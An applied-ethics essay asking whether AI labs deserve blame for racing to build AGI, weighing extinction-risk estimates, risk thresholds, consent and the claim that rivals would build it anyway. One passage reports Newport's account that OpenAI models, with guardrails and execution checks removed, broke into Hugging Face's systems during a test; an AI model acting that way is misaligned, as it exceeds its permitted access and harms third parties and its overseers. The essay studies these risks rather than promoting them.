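# Can an AI Lab Be Blamed for the Consequences of Racing to Build AGI?

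## What would it mean to fault a lab for the race?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Some of the people who run these companies, and many who work in them, believe that AGI or whatever follows it could kill everyone. One reason they give for continuing is that a less careful company would otherwise build AGI first. Whether anyone deserves moral blame for this is a question in applied ethics that draws on older debates about imposing risks on other people, taking part in wrongs that would happen anyway, and what a company, as opposed to the people in it, can be responsible for. The legal question is separate, since a company can do wrong without breaking the law.

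A hypothetical example, the shutdown case, makes the question easier to handle. A leader runs one of four AI labs, each with a one in four chance of building AGI first. The leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if this lab gets there first and 30% if a rival does. Catastrophe here means human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. The leader could close the lab but expects the other three to continue regardless, and keeps it running. The example is not based on a real executive or on anyone's actual estimates.

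By the leader's own figures, carrying on leaves the world with a 25% chance of catastrophe (a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of 30%). Shutting down leaves it with a 30% chance, because one of the other three labs will then win. So carrying on looks five percentage points safer. But it also leaves a 2.5% chance (a quarter of 10%) that the leader's own lab causes the catastrophe, and closing the lab would reduce that chance to zero. Much of the disagreement about the case is over whether the five-point difference or the 2.5% chance should weigh more. The calculation also depends on the assumptions that somebody will certainly build AGI and that the three rivals will work at the same speed and with the same care after one competitor leaves, which real rivals might not do.

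A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In the usual account, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work even faster. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend, or at least to behave as they intend.

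In a race, each lab hurries partly because the others do. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, gives two reasons why developers continue despite the danger they see: commercial incentives, and the belief that less responsible competitors would abuse the technology or build it less safely. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasises the money, writing that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. The losers of most commercial races lose their investment, but if the developers' fears are right, a faulty system from the winner of this race could kill people who had no part in it.

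### Four questions that blame runs together

Someone who says that a lab is "at fault" for the race may be answering any of four questions:

1. Did the lab cause the harm?
2. Was it wrong to continue? Wrongness belongs to an act, and a wrong act is one that ought not to have been done.
3. Is the leader blameworthy? Blameworthiness belongs to a person, who deserves blame for an act.
4. Is the company itself to blame, over and above anyone who works there?

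If a pharmacist hands a customer the wrong tablets and the customer ends up in hospital, the pharmacist has caused the harm, and handing over those tablets was wrong. But most people would blame the pharmacist only a little if this happened in the eleventh hour of a shift, with no colleague to check the order and the two drugs in near-identical boxes on the same shelf. They would mostly blame the pharmacy chain, which had cut the second pharmacist from the rota and ignored complaints about the boxes. And there may be no villain at head office, only one manager who trimmed a budget, another who chose a supplier, and somebody who filed the complaints in the wrong place.

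Small changes to the case can change some of the answers and not others. If the tablets were the right ones and the customer had an allergy that nobody could have known about, the pharmacist caused the harm but did nothing wrong. If the pharmacist could not read the prescription, guessed the dose and happened to get it right, there was no harm, but guessing was still wrong and the pharmacist deserves blame for it.

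The long shift is an excuse. It lessens the blame, but the act was still wrong. A justification shows that the act was not wrong, as when a pharmacist dispenses a drug with dangerous side effects because the customer would die without it. People who defend AI labs often switch from one to the other. "A rival would build it more dangerously" is a justification, and if it succeeds, the leader in the shutdown case has nothing to apologise for. "The race left us no real choice" is only an excuse, so the lab ought to have stopped even if that defence succeeds.

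The four questions can have different answers in the shutdown case too. If a rival builds AGI first and catastrophe follows, the leader's lab did not build the fatal system, though it may have led the rival to build it sooner. If nobody's AGI goes wrong, nobody has caused any harm, but we can still ask whether the leader should have run the risk. In the pharmacy case, the chain seems to deserve more blame than all its managers combined. That makes it hard to accept the objection that a company has no mind of its own, so blaming it is just shorthand for blaming its members. Like the chain, a lab has policies, incentives and a board that can outlast any leader.

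### What people inside the labs have said

This argument matters in practice because some people in the industry believe something like what the leader believes. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly backed Coxon's account. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

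Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He took a similar view in his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. City AM also reports Anthropic's reply to the row, which was that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together.

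Marks joined the same exchange in a personal capacity but gave no percentage. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In his account, developers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them, and their plan, so far as one exists, is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors.

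The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had gone further in the autumn of 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explained why he was about to take a job at the company. He put a "double-digit" probability on this technology destroying the entire future of the human species, and he thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk a prudent civilisation would accept. He also thought the medical and economic benefits did not justify the gamble. The only viable justification he could see was that someone else might build it anyway. He did not conclude that Anthropic should close, so his position is close to the leader's in the shutdown case, though as an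 employee he has no power to close the company.

Executives have said similar things. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also said that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

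OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how much is at stake (quoted in Willison, 2026). He favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules for everyone. A few days earlier, on August 28, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

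These numbers are very weak evidence of how large the risk is. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, and plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower, some at effectively zero, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. An older survey suggests that the worry is not limited to lab employees. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan cites both figures, which predate current models by years.

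The statements are stronger as evidence of what people in the labs believe. Critics reply that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that suits incumbents. Axios reports that charge, and its reporters add that dozens of insiders have sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. The share filing can't resolve this dispute, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits. Carlsmith's statement is harder to explain as marketing, because he told readers that his new employer might help to end the human species and that everyone who works there should face that fact.

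None of these people gives separate figures for their own lab and its rivals, though the shutdown case depends on that distinction. Marks comes closest when he reports the belief that competitors are less responsible. The gap between 10% and 30% is therefore an assumption that favours the leader, and a real executive who relied on a similar assumption would have to defend it.

### If the danger is not real

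Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the insiders are wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible. If one is possible, he says, building it will require many key technical innovations, and making large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) ever bigger will not be nearly enough. He treats recursive self-improvement as an old futurist trope that lets people skip the technical details.

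In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that the danger instead comes from a certain kind of agent, an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step towards a goal, carries out the answer, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarm. The trouble starts when a lab gives one hacking tools, removes the model's guardrails, drops the checks on what the program may execute, and lets it run unsupervised for days. Newport believes that OpenAI did much of this in the summer of 2026, when its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He expects more cyber mayhem of this sort, but not extinction.

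Other doubters draw on history. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios. According to Derek Thompson's summary in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they place AI in the same line of technologies as electricity, the car and the internet.

If Newport is right, both of the leader's percentages fall to about zero, and the five-point advantage of carrying on disappears. The leader can no longer argue that a rival would be more likely to end the world. It could still be charged with negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. Judging that charge means asking, as in product safety, how likely the harm was, how bad it was, and how much it would have cost the lab to prevent it. Newport's answer to the last question is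 "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue, which seems too quick given what Anthropic told investors about its dependence on frontier models. A lab could also reply that it has to test dangerous agents because attackers will run them anyway. But that is a reason to test them in securely contained environments, and the Hugging Face test was not securely contained. By late September, *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (Newport, 2026) was calling for an investigation. Newport is angry partly at people who believe they may kill billions and continue, and whether a sincere but mistaken belief adds to their blame is a separate question.

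There are reasons not to rely too heavily on Newport's view. People have talked about self-improving machines since the 1960s, but that is not evidence against them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing describes models that write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. This looks like an early stage of the loop that Newport dismisses, although it does not show that the loop ends in superintelligence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who writes about how to be a responsible sceptic, says it would be nice to dismiss the whole outlook as the work of charlatans, but that too many well-informed people take it seriously, including AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records.

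The harder question comes back even if the leader thinks Newport is probably right. Suppose the leader gives Newport a 90% chance of being right and keeps the original figures for the other 10%. The chance of catastrophe is then 2.5% if the lab carries on and 3% if it closes.

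## May anyone impose a risk of death on everyone?

If the leader in the shutdown case ran the only lab able to build AGI, closing it would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe to zero, because nobody would build AGI. If the leader carried on, the chance would be 10% on the original figures, or 1% if Newport has a 90% chance of being right. The leader could no longer argue that someone else would build AGI anyway, so the defence would have to rest on how AGI would benefit people and on whether they agreed to the risk.

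The statistician Olle Häggström (2025) also uses a 1% risk in an example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Almost anyone would say no. If each of them has forty years left, a 1% chance of death shortens each life by about five months on average, which is far more than the five minutes saved.

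Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a model called GPT-5. He sees three differences, and he thinks they all give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has:

1. The taxi example stipulates the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI.
2. The stakes are far larger on both sides, with a useful product for millions of customers set against eight billion lives.
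3. The driver asked the passengers, whereas Altman asked almost nobody.

The first difference needs some defence, since a risk that nobody can measure might turn out smaller than people fear. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of a revolver that you have checked carefully and concluded is empty. You would say that you know it is unloaded. But if somebody then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger, you can reasonably refuse. You have learned nothing new about the gun, but you now need much better evidence that it is empty. Häggström similarly concludes that AI developers have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

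The second difference is less convincing. Larger stakes call for more caution only if the possible loss has grown faster than the possible gain. Häggström says that in both cases the harm would be many orders of magnitude greater than the intended benefit. That is plausible for one more chatbot but much less obvious for an AGI that might cure most diseases.

Häggström finds one earlier case of people putting everything on the planet at risk. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of them doubted it, and three worked through the problem more carefully. They concluded in their report that ignition was very unlikely, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project went ahead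 with the Trinity test in July 1945. Häggström finds OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 eerily similar. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released the model.

The physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so nobody could have read that last sentence beforehand and ignored it, though the doubts predated the report. The physicists could also calculate how much energy the bomb would release and how quickly hot air would lose it. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a new AI will turn on them, so Trinity is a poor precedent for going ahead.

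### How much risk is too much?

A ban on imposing any risk at all would forbid nearly everything. Häggström would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, which is about as likely as a one-in-a-million event happening five times in a row. Crossing a street is far more dangerous. He points out that it even carries a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. The limit on acceptable risk must therefore be above 10⁻³⁰.

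Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply probability by loss when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast.

The dispute goes back to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. Someone who always reasons this way will end up acting on whichever far-fetched possibility has the highest stakes. For example, Häggström cites a conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If those people count, the one in a million risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives instead of 8,000. If humanity might also settle other galaxies,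 some estimates are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk means an expected loss of trillions of lives, so nobody could justify crossing a street.

Hansson worries instead that averages are a good guide only when similar choices come up repeatedly. If a region expects 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, a seat belt law will save about a hundred people every year. But a single choice between a 0.1% chance of killing fifty people and a 10% chance of killing one has no long run in which the luck evens out. He thinks some extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war, could never be evened out, however many decisions people made by the same rule. Human extinction must be one of them.

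Ignoring small risks does not work either, because anyone can divide a large risk into small ones. If a million separate acts each have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

This dispute doesn't help the leader much, because 10% and 1% are not tiny probabilities. They amount to 800 million and 80 million expected deaths. Someone who distrusts such figures can look instead at the risks that societies usually tolerate. According to Hansson, most proposed thresholds below which a lethal risk needs no attention fall between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He is reporting what people accept, which may not be what they should accept. Still, the leader's 10% is a thousand times one in 10,000.

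Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, has a much higher limit than those. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he says he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström describes it slightly differently, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson sees no good reason to halt AI development, and says Aaronson's reason is his hope that AI will save us from other threats.

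Risking everyone's lives for safety is easier to defend than risking them for knowledge, because in the first case people were already in danger. Aaronson believes the AI race has a safety benefit. He puts the chance that it plays a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher.

Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits. Many researchers also think the risk is above 2%. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if people develop AI that outperforms humans at every task.

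Even someone who accepts a 2% risk has to decide whether it covers one release or all of them together. Häggström argues that if the risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from every other company. If each release carries a separate 2% risk of ending the world, the total risk passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be about one in 1,700.

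This sum assumes that surviving one release is no evidence that we will survive the next. If the main uncertainty is whether today's alignment methods work at all, every safe release is some evidence that they do, and the total risk grows more slowly. But that evidence is weak when each model is more capable than the last. In any case, a limit on acceptable risk makes sense only if it covers the whole enterprise, because a lab that applies it separately to each product can stay within it every time and still probably destroy the world.

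### The cost of waiting

The alternative to AGI considered so far is a world in which AI kills nobody, but about 170,000 people a day still die of other causes in that world. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI, starts from these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

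About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AGI could save all of them, delaying it for a year would let 0.75% of the people now alive die. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if the leading lab launches now and 9% if it launches after another year of safety work. Launching now leaves an average of 7.2 billion survivors. Waiting leaves 7.94 billion people alive at launch, of whom an average of 7.225 billion survive, so the delay saves about 25 million people. If the extra year cut the risk only to 9.5%, the delay would instead lead to about 14 million more deaths. To break even, the delay must cut the risk by just under 0.7 percentage points. This is slightly less than 0.75 because some of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

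This is a serious argument, and it can favour launching while the danger is still high. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for four years. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the safety gained, so by this argument the lab should launch even though the risk of extinction is still about 6.6%.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of people. He assumes that the average person has forty years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the average if people kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. Each person would risk forty years to gain 1,360, whereas the taxi passengers risked decades for five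 minutes. If superintelligence adds only twenty years, the 97% limit drops to 33%.

In practice a developer can also choose when to launch, so Bostrom works out the best delay for different levels of risk and different rates of progress on safety. These are some of the results from the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
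|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate speed, because waiting is pointless if the work achieves nothing and soon over if it goes very fast. The best delay is also longer if people care less about distant years of life than about near ones. With a discount of 3% a year, the best choice for a 50% risk that never improves changes from launching now to never launching.

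Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an actual AGI to study, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

A simplification in Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people an average of forty more years, he assumes that one in forty of them dies every year, which would be 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people alive today are not close to death. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula favors launching immediately, while a count based on 62 million deaths a year favors waiting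 four years.

Both calculations also assume that AGI would lower death rates for everyone as soon as it arrived. But new treatments need clinical trials and factories, as Bostrom says when discussing what slightly weaker AI could do for medicine. If AGI prevented only half of all deaths in its first year, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall by half, to about a third of a percentage point.

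Bostrom also makes the large assumption that only people alive today matter. He does this deliberately and leaves future generations for later work, though his earlier writing gave them great weight. Delay would mean only that future people live a little later, whereas extinction would mean that they never live. Counting one future person for each person alive today would halve the break-even point again. Counting all 10¹⁶ would lower it to about one in 170 million, but would also bring back the worry about Pascal. Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) says that each of us will die, "but we had better not all die on the same day", because human history and heritage would be lost as well.

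In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another critic there that counting only existing people might be one component of a more plausible view, but that he would not endorse it all things considered. Another commenter defended his focus on the living, citing a survey in which people asked a plain question about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. The survey is some evidence that many people think roughly this way, but it doesn't show that they are right.

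People who do care about future generations might still accept some risk from AGI if it would protect humanity from other catastrophes. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two dangers and finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. More worryingly, Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. So the answer depends partly on who is weighing the risks, which in the lone lab is the leader.

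### Who would have to agree?

A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against the patient's wishes does wrong, even if the odds favour the operation and it goes well. So Bostrom's comparison of AGI to surgery suggests that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify imposing the risk. When a critic raised this point online, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis like his could help inform it. But AGI would be a single operation on eight billion patients with different interests. By his account, old, sick or poor people should generally want it sooner than young, comfortable people.

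In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent at all. He also suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no data for this, and somebody with a terminal illness might well answer differently. But a developer who overrides people's answers because a formula gives a better one is being paternalistic, and a mistake would kill everyone.

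Giving each person a veto would not work. Hansson points out that you could then stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from burning coal to heat your house, which would lead to "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that a universal veto would have blocked most of the technological progress that made people rich, so he doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can apply to projects on this scale.

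Philosophers sometimes appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson thinks this fails too, because reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty and nobody has shown that they would reach agreement. For example, someone whose Faust parameter is zero is not obliged to move towards Aaronson's 2%.

He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed to it. Driving more or less meets this condition, because we endanger each other when we drive, but traffic laws limit the danger and we all get around faster.

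A lone AGI lab does much worse, because it endangers a farmer in Malawi who does nothing to endanger the lab. The farmer could still benefit overall if superintelligence cures malaria and the cure reaches Malawi, and on Bostrom's assumptions poor people have more to gain than rich people. But a fair system would need a way to ensure that the farmer gets a share of the gains, and a lab's good intentions are not enough to ensure it.

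Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make decisions about it, and then looking for combinations that seem wrong. The leader of the lone lab is in all three groups. Nearly everyone else is exposed and may benefit, but decides nothing. The leader shares the danger, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. That counts in the leader's favour, but being willing to risk their own life does not give them permission to risk anyone else's.

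A collective decision could replace the individual veto. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says we currently have nothing of the kind. He adds that AGI would transform work and society so thoroughly that people deserve a say even if it went well. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

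No institution can hold such a vote. An American election would include only about one in twenty-five of the people at risk, and children and future generations could not vote in any election. A majority also normally has no right to vote to kill a minority, but here the majority would be accepting the same risk for itself, which makes the decision fairer than most votes to endanger other people.

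A lab might reply that it already has a weaker kind of consent, because elected governments could stop it and have not. This reply would have some force if legislators had understood the question and chosen to leave the lab alone. It is much weaker if nobody has asked voters, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, would like AI development to slow down.

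A lone developer who faced a 10% risk would therefore be wrong to launch without at least trying to get a public decision of this kind. With no rivals, the main drawback of asking is the delay. By the head count above, a year's delay would be worthwhile if safety work cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points in that time. The leader in the shutdown case, however, has three rivals and will say that they won't wait for the result.

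## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

Carlsmith thinks that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it, but he doesn't think every argument of this form is good. In his example of a bad one, someone says that other people will build it regardless, "and I want to be part of the action". That person may be right about the other people, but gives no reason to think that one more company in the race would make anyone better off. The leader in the shutdown case has such a reason, because the lab is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe.

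Replaceability is the claim that if one agent refuses to do something, another will do it, so refusing changes little. This claim is about consequences, so we can test it by comparing what happens if the leader stays with what happens if they close the lab. Some people think it is wrong for anyone to build a machine that could kill everyone, regardless of how those outcomes compare, but that is a separate objection.

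### How much safer does the lab have to be?

By the leader's figures, the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the lab stays in the race and 30% if it closes. The five-point difference is the lab's one-in-four chance of winning multiplied by the 20-point gap between its risk and its rivals' risk.

But suppose the lab's presence makes everybody hurry, which adds x percentage points to the risk no matter who wins. The total risk if the lab stays is then 25 + x percent, so staying is safer only if x is below 5.

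The margin is much smaller for a lab that is only slightly safer than its rivals. If the leader's lab carries a 28% risk instead of 10%, staying gives a total of 29.5%, and half a point of extra haste is enough to cancel the benefit. The table shows how large x can be before staying stops being safer, if every rival carries a 30% risk:

| Risk if this lab wins | Lab has a 10% chance of winning | 25% chance | 50% chance |
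|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 1 point | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 28% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |

A safer lab does more good when it is more likely to win, so it can offset more of the risk it adds by spurring rivals to go faster. But rivals presumably work hardest to catch the front-runner, so the labs that can offset the most risk may also add the most.

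x is easier to think about in terms of time. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that AGI would arrive a year later if the leader closed the lab. The risk after closing would then be 27% instead of 30%, and the advantage of staying would fall from five points to two. A delay of about 21 months would eliminate the advantage. If safety work removed half of the remaining risk each year, a delay of three months would be enough. For the lab with a 28% risk, the delay needed is about eight weeks at the slower rate and nine days at the faster one.

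The advantage of staying in the race also depends on which rivals gain the lab's chance of winning if it closes. Suppose the three rivals carry risks of 20%, 30% and 40%, which still average 30%. If the leader's researchers all move to the most careful rival and take the lab's whole chance of winning with them, closing results in a risk of 27.5%, only 2.5 percentage points higher than staying. If they all move to the most reckless rival, closing results in a risk 7.5 points higher than staying. People who chose to work at a careful lab would probably prefer another careful lab, which weakens the leader's argument.

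In *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a similar complication in ordinary careers. If you refused a job, the person who took it would leave another job empty, and somebody else would fill that one. Todd argues that the consequences of your choice include every step in this chain, so it is too simple to compare yourself only with the person who would take the job instead.

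### Does one more lab speed up the race?

Nobody has measured x, though there are good reasons to think competition adds to the danger. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company cuts safety testing to launch sooner, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. They can all end up spending less on safety than they would like while holding roughly the same positions as before. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes some safety research less useful. Much of that research evaluates how dangerous a model is, which is of little use if the developer won't slow down after a bad result.

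Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this problem mathematically. A lab gains by arriving earlier, but everyone else bears part of the danger it adds by speeding up. In the model, three racing labs get through the takeoff, the period when AI improves fastest, in 18 months. A research rule binding all three would stretch this to 69 months. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, those 51 extra months would cut a 30% risk to about 19%. That is a bigger improvement than the leader expects from staying in the race.

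In Gan's model, each lab also races harder when there are more labs, provided that the total danger from a given level of research does not depend on how many labs share the research. That suggests x is above zero. But Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so a single lab's x may be small. (Restraint is not quite the same as closing, because a lab that restrains itself is still competing.) The leader also cannot assume that governments have dealt with the problem. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and in the model it does not slow the race.

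*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. People played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster, but choosing it built up a player's risk of losing out. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end. They turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

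This result could weaken the leader's case in two ways. If a careful lab pulls ahead, its rivals may become more reckless. If it falls behind, it may stop being careful, and the 10% figure would then be out of date. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and regulators. But the players bore their own risks, while a lab imposes most of its risk on other people and so has less reason to be careful than they did.

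AI companies have reacted to each other's releases. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that worked similarly four months later. Rivals can therefore follow quickly once somebody has demonstrated that an idea works. But we can't tell from these cases how long the rivals would have taken otherwise, because Google already had chatbots in its laboratories and many researchers were already trying to get models to reason.

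Anthropic's history supports both sides. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it publicly until the following March, several months after ChatGPT. The delay did not prevent a rush, because OpenAI started one anyway. Carlsmith says the company has taken costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, but he also says its researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, and gives Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. Amodei did that work at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed, so it is better evidence of what a few talented people can do than of what one extra company does.

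A careful lab might also make its rivals safer, reducing x or even making it negative. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This looks like imitation, although governments were asking for such policies at the time. Bad practices can spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic has quietly weakened its own policy. He has not looked into them in detail and thinks the changes may have been reasonable, but he says they show the limits of voluntary policies, especially as competition intensifies.

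Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study frontier models and publish what it finds, demonstrate alarming behaviour in those models, and push for regulation and better industry norms. He feels worse about the current situation when he imagines it without Anthropic. He wrote this shortly before joining the company, so his estimate is not impartial, but he points out some of its weaknesses himself. A comparison between the world with and without Anthropic has to include whatever its staff would be doing instead, and it may mislead because the company has drawn so many safety researchers away from other places. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when this would cost it a lot of money.

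This evidence is too rough to estimate x to within a percentage point. A lab that is only two points safer than its rivals therefore cannot use this argument to justify staying, because its total advantage is only half a point. The leader of a much safer lab has a better case. If safety research is slow, one such lab out of four would do more harm than good only if it brought AGI forward by nearly two years, which seems unlikely when three similar labs would remain without it. If safety research is fast, a speedup of three months would be enough, and nobody can rule that out.

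### The weapons scientist's defence

Philosophers discussed this kind of defence long before AI labs used it. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if they turn the job down someone else will take it. Glover points out that almost any wrong would be defensible on these grounds, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. But he also thinks that we should judge acts by their consequences, and that the argument is very hard to refute if we do.

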